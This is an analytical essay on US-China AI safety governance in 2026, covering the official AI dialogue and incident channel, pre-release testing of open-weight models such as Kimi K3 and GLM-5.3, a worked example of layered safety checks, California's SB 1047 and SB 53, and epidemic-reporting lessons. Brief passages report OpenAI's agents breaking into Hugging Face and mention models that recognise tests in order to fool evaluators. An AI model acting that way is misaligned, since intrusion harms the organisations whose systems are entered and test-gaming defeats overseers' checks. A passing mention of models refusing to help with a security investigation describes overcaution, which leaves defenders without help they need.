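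For AI, the worrying precedent of Sverdlovsk matters more than the encouraging one of the missile treaty. Chinese professors have shown they can bring a general concern home and help make it official, as Soviet scientists sometimes did. But an AI accident at a Chinese laboratory would be embarrassing, technically complicated and easy to hide for a while. State-linked participants might be unable to tell foreigners the truth, or might not know it.

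### The government talks of 2026

An official agreement to report accidents could reduce this problem. After Trump's visit in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up an AI dialogue, their first formal discussion of AI risks since May 2024. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but progress was slower. In early September, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about coming talks, said only that the two sides were in communication on AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York that also covered AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

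Xi visited Washington a few days later. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI incidents. It said the "next round" would be in November, so Beijing apparently counted the September discussions as a round. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

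On 10 November, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. They would also have a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

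Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed "superintelligence" among the areas for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. By early December there seemed to be no public account of a separate AI session in November. Officials may have held one privately or postponed it, and there is no public evidence that the incident channel is working yet.

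Official talks could make Track II less necessary. Governments can make commitments that professors can't, and a warning about an escaped model should go straight to someone who can act on it. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told NPR that Track II talks can buy time and prepare the ground but can't replace government leadership.

For now, though, the official talks seem to give Track II more to do. Somebody has to work out what counts as a serious incident, how sure a government should be before it sends an alert, and how much it can say without revealing a company's secrets. Bessent and He are economic officials with many other things to negotiate. Experts from Tsinghua, CAICT and their American counterparts could draft possible answers and test them in exercises like those Xiao proposed.

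American experts at a Brookings discussion in October suggested similarly modest work. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding more over time. Matt Sheehan suggests that technical experts compare how they build sandboxes that really contain a model, and how they test models that notice they are being tested. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is the right approach at this stage, because he thinks the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data such negotiations need. If he is right, experts will have years of work to do before governments can agree on much.

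Chan also says Beijing's "green light from the top" matters. A professor at a state university can discuss AI accidents with Americans more safely once Xi has agreed to a dialogue about them. But the permission could disappear again. Formal talks stopped for two years after the meeting in May 2024. After the Shenzhen summit, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could test the fragile détente. Unofficial talks continued through the last break, but their survival through a worse one would depend largely on Beijing, which can stop most of the Chinese participants from attending.

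## Whether the gaps raise the risk of catastrophe

Chinese institutions are weakest at examining unreleased models, criticising ministries, and telling foreigners about accidents. These gaps make a catastrophe more likely only if they would change the outcome of some particular case. Following one case from start to finish in both countries can help show whether they would.

### A dangerous test result before a release

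Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of its best model in two weeks. Its safety team turns off the safeguards, as anyone who downloaded the model could, and finds worrying but inconclusive evidence that the model would seriously help someone planning a mass-casualty attack. Meanwhile, a competitor is about to release a similar model.

At a Chinese company, the safety team and its managers would know about the result. The CAC would probably know only if the company told it. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study of Chinese AI as a threat to American security, notes that Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. So officials could find out almost anything they thought to ask about. But the compulsory assessment before a launch mostly concerns content, and a company could complete it truthfully without mentioning the result. The 2023 measures on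 generative AI also cover only services for the public in China, so a company that uploaded its model's weights to a foreign website before launching a service at home might not have to file anything first.

The rules for emergencies wouldn't help much. According to Concordia AI, TC260's 2025 guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and they class an AI sharing hacking techniques as harmful content. Officials grade an incident by the importance of the services or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. A test result hasn't harmed anyone yet, so it would barely count under these criteria. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September has the same limitation, and Thorbecke calls such arrangements "inherently retroactive".

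Almost nobody outside the company would have the result to publish. A hired tester could publish it under a contract like the one Concordia AI had with DeepSeek. An employee could leak it, but would have no whistleblower law to rely on.

However, the company's managers, the CAC or any senior official who called the company could stop the release. Remler, writing about military uses of commercial AI, says that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party. An order to hold back a model would be just as hard to refuse. The Chinese chain is therefore most likely to break between the safety team and the first official.

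An American company's result would probably reach more people. METR might hear of it if the company had invited METR in. The executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release. Asia Society notes that these reviews focus on cyberattacks, so they could miss a biological danger. However, the Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model, and forbids it to mislead the public about such risks. The law also protects employees who report these risks to the authorities.

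But hardly anyone outside the company could stop the release. No federal agency has clear power to block it, and neither does METR. The government can improvise, as it did in 2026 when the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, but it is unclear whether the government could do the same to an open-weight model within a few days. The American system is most likely to fail at the last step, when several outsiders know about the danger and the company publishes the weights anyway.

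An independent Chinese tester would strengthen the weakest part of China's safety process, but only if companies gave it access to their models before release. Without that access, it would know no more about a model than other outsiders until the model was released.

A milder version of this case occurred in July 2026. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Four days before that deadline, the British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. It was also better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model in this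 area.

Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The release was defensible because closed models were much more dangerous. But under the policy DeepSeek adopted in December, a model that beat every open competitor would have needed an ethics committee's approval.

The two institutes could test K3 in time because Moonshot had put it online eleven days before the weights were due. Releasing a model online first is an easy way to get some of the benefit of pre-deployment access, since anyone with an account can look for dangers while the company can still withhold the weights. American officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its publications, but it published this one. A government tester may find it easier to publish bad news about a foreign company than about a domestic one. No Chinese state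 tester seems to have published anything comparable on K3 during those eleven days.

### What another tester adds

Another tester reduces the danger only if it catches dangerous models that the others miss. In an invented example, 1,000 dangerous models go through three checks, which on their own would miss 40, 50 and 70 per cent of them. The first check misses 400. If the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses half of those 400, which leaves 200. The third check is poor, but if its mistakes are independent too, it catches 30 per cent of the remaining 200. That leaves 140 models, or 14 per cent of the original 1,000, that pass all three checks.

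Now suppose the third check misses every model that the second missed, along with some that the second caught. It then catches none of the remaining 200, so 20 per cent of the dangerous models pass, the same share as without a third check. Making it as good as the second wouldn't help if it still missed the same models.

Testers who share a supervisor may make the same mistakes because they follow the same standard. If Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both adopt the tests of the TC260 group they help lead, a model that has learned to recognise those tests could fool both.

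A supervisor can also ignore a tester's warning. Suppose the three checks are independent, but all three testers report to one supervisor, who fails to act on a fifth of the dangerous models they catch. Of 1,000 dangerous models, the checks catch 860 and the supervisor stops 688, so 312 get through. Suppose instead that the third tester publishes its own results, and that publication is enough to stop a release. The supervisor then stops 640 of the 800 models that the first two checks catch, leaving 360. The third tester catches 30 per cent of these, so 252 get through.

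| Arrangement, with invented numbers | Dangerous models that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 200 |
| Three independent checks | 140 |
| Three checks, the third repeating the second's mistakes | 200 |
| Three independent checks under an official who ignores a fifth of what they catch | 312 |
| The same, but the third tester publishes and this stops the release | 252 |

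The last row overstates the effect of publishing results, since companies often carry on after a bad report. But even perfect checks would let 200 dangerous models through if the official ignored a fifth of the warnings. China could therefore spend heavily on better tests and still gain less from them than from one mediocre tester who didn't answer to that official.

Real Chinese testers differ more than those in the example. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, while Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng Yi's institute depend mainly on rival cities. The three have tested for different things, and each has some reason to point out what the others missed. These differences would help most with an ordinary fault in an ordinary company's model. If China's leaders had publicly championed the model, all three would probably face the same pressure to keep quiet.

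Western testers' work also overlaps. The British and American institutes tested K3 together and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so their joint report counts as roughly one check. Models that notice they are being tested are as much a problem for METR as for CAICT. A nonprofit's funding and legal form make it less likely that the same official can suppress its results, but they don't guarantee that it makes different technical mistakes.

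### Companies that changed without domestic nonprofits

The best evidence that the gaps matter little is that three Chinese companies became more cautious between August and October 2026, even though no domestic nonprofit seems to have made them.

On 14 August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as an online service but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to strengthen its safeguards in the meantime and give selected security partners access under controlled conditions. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws in software, but its ability to exploit them rose further than the designers had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of that ability, up from the previous version's 24.4 per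 cent. Z.ai admitted in the model's documentation, quoted in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that these skills had grown faster than expected.

Z.ai's situation was thus close to the one in the worked case, and Z.ai disclosed it publicly itself. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

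Moonshot went further in October and weakened a model's hacking ability before releasing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed material on hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the simulated environments where the model practised. Moonshot said it didn't want its open models to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent.

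ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced a new department for alignment and preparedness the same month. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relays a report that no other Chinese frontier laboratory had one. ByteDance wants the department to make AI agents safer and to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门* (2026). ByteDance had also formed a department for AI data and safety in August, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes work mostly on the supply and quality of training data.

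The state may have encouraged some of this. A week before Moonshot's announcement, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. The proposal came too late to explain Moonshot's decision, because a company has to filter its data before training. But Graylin and colleagues summarise earlier press reports, from July, of meetings between officials and large technology firms about restricting foreign access to China's best models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they felt no pressure to close their models, so either the talks hadn't reached them or they preferred not to say.

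Foreign pressure is at least as likely an explanation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. Chinese companies can also copy safety practices from foreign competitors without a Chinese nonprofit to recommend them. OpenAI has had a "preparedness" team since 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their best hacking models.

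But the three changes were modest. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. It had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The licence is also lenient. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual turnover that want to offer the model as a service, so criminal gangs are unlikely to need one.

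Moonshot gave up more, since buyers want strong models and it deliberately made K3.1 Pro weaker in one area. The model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. ByteDance's department began hiring only in October, and it is too early to know whether the department can delay a product.

An independent Chinese tester could have made Z.ai's two weeks more useful by examining the online version, publishing its results before 28 August, and saying whether the new safeguards justified releasing the weights. The best-known public objection came instead from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who warned that open models with such skills would make attacks much worse. He may well have been right, but OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had just broken into another company.

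### Compliance, growth and copies nobody can recall

The argument that the gaps matter starts with what companies do when nobody requires anything of them. Several of Graylin's sources argued that American chip restrictions make Chinese laboratories, which mostly treat safety as compliance, more likely to cut corners on testing. These sources have an interest in saying so, since they want the chips. But their argument is plausible, and if it is right, a company in a hurry may not run the test that the worked case begins with, which would leave regulators with no result to act on.

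The officials who could demand more testing often want AI to grow quickly. Graylin writes that superiors judge regional leaders by job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A dangerous model might eventually cause unrest, but delaying a local company's release would hurt jobs, growth, and innovation almost immediately. The state also has its stake in DeepSeek to protect, although the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control in the company's 50-billion-yuan funding round, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

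American officials also want their AI industry to grow, but an American nonprofit can oppose both a company and the officials who support it and still keep its staff and funding. In China the same state promotes and regulates AI, so if officials reject a warning internally, the public may never hear it.

Late warnings are much less useful for models with open weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The British institute has warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had earlier estimated that open models lag behind closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. With that lag, people may be able to download models by summer 2027 that can do whatever the best closed models can do in December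 2026.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. A release that gives attackers new abilities may therefore do less harm than it first appears to, if engineers fix software quickly enough. Biology is different because nobody can vaccinate a population within days of a new pathogen appearing.

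The gaps probably add little to the danger from AI-aided hacking. Chinese officials worry about attacks on their own infrastructure, companies measure hacking skills anyway because the same skills help them sell coding tools, and foreign institutes test Chinese models for these skills. The gaps matter more for biological misuse and loss of control, where companies have less commercial reason to test and harm may not be visible until it is very large. They matter most when the model is open-weight and a state investor is waiting for its release.

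### What Western nonprofits have changed

How much China loses by having so few safety nonprofits depends on what nonprofits achieve elsewhere. Two California bills give a fair idea of that, because state senator Scott Wiener introduced both and some of the same nonprofits sponsored both. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it to a legislator or help develop it.

The first bill, SB 1047, failed. Its sponsors in 2024 included Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut them down, and barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers for violations. The bill would have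 addressed the weakest point of the American chain by giving an official a legal reason to try to stop the release. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, whose sponsors again included Encode. Large developers now have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. The accusation may have been mistaken, but the group could make it because OpenAI had published a legally binding promise.

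The nonprofits were not solely responsible for SB 53. After his veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and their recommendations favoured transparency. Anthropic also endorsed the bill. But the nonprofit sponsors helped to write it and kept campaigning on the issue after the veto. It is hard to imagine a Chinese university doing that after a veto by the State Council.

Their successful bill, SB 53, was also the weaker of the two. It makes a company tell the public about a danger but still lets it release the model. Developers likewise adopted METR's idea of a responsible scaling policy and later weakened the parts that might have made them pause. So a Chinese METR would be unlikely to stop many releases, but it might get companies to write down what they test for and what they find. Those records would be more useful in China than in America because Chinese officials have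 the power to act on them.

### Whether bad news reaches the top

That power is useful only if officials hear of a danger in time. No Chinese company is publicly known to have told regulators that an unreleased model was too dangerous, so the nearest comparison is disease outbreaks, where doctors and local officials had to pass on news that their superiors didn't want.

SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. By January provincial health experts had written a report on it. Officials treated the report as secret, and the public learned little until February. In early April the health minister said Beijing had only a dozen cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew of about 60 in a single military hospital. He wrote to two Chinese-language broadcasters. Neither used the letter, but *Time* magazine reported what he said. On 20 April the government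 dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official case count from 37 to more than 300.

China then built an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national centre for disease control, without going through local officials. When an unfamiliar pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the system reportedly failed because hospitals deferred to local health officials, who wanted to decide what went into it. The centre's director learned of the outbreak on 30 December from local notices leaked online. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues in a private chat.

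Even after the news reached national leaders, officials kept it from the public for days. Documents obtained by the Associated Press describe a private teleconference on 14 January in which the head of the National Health Commission called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. The government did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

On 11 January, Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist at a public research centre in Shanghai, allowed a colleague in Australia to publish the virus's genome, which laboratories around the world needed to develop tests and vaccines. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". His case shows that a scientist at a state institution can publish something of great importance without permission, but the closure may deter others from doing the same.

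Western governments also mishandled early warnings. In the United States, independent universities and a free press did not guarantee that the public heard the truth promptly. In February 2020 Helen Chu, a researcher in Seattle, wanted to test samples from a flu study for the new coronavirus, but officials refused because her laboratory lacked the right approvals. Her team tested some anyway and found an infected local teenager, which was evidence that the virus was already spreading there. Officials told the team to stop. The same month, President Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was "deadly stuff" while playing it down in public. Woodward didn't publish the remark until September.

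Chu and Jiang could both find out the facts without asking the people who wanted to hide them, because patients in many hospitals gave doctors independent evidence of an epidemic. A dangerous result from an unreleased AI model may exist only on one company's computers, and a rival laboratory can't discover it independently. This makes AI dangers harder for outsiders to detect than epidemics in both countries.

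Chinese regulators have one advantage over the health officials of 2019. They deal directly with a few large developers, so a warning doesn't have to pass through thousands of hospitals and a city government. But someone at the company still has to report the problem, and the official who receives the report has to act quickly. A six-day delay like the one in January 2020 would have used up more than half of the eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the deadline for releasing its weights.
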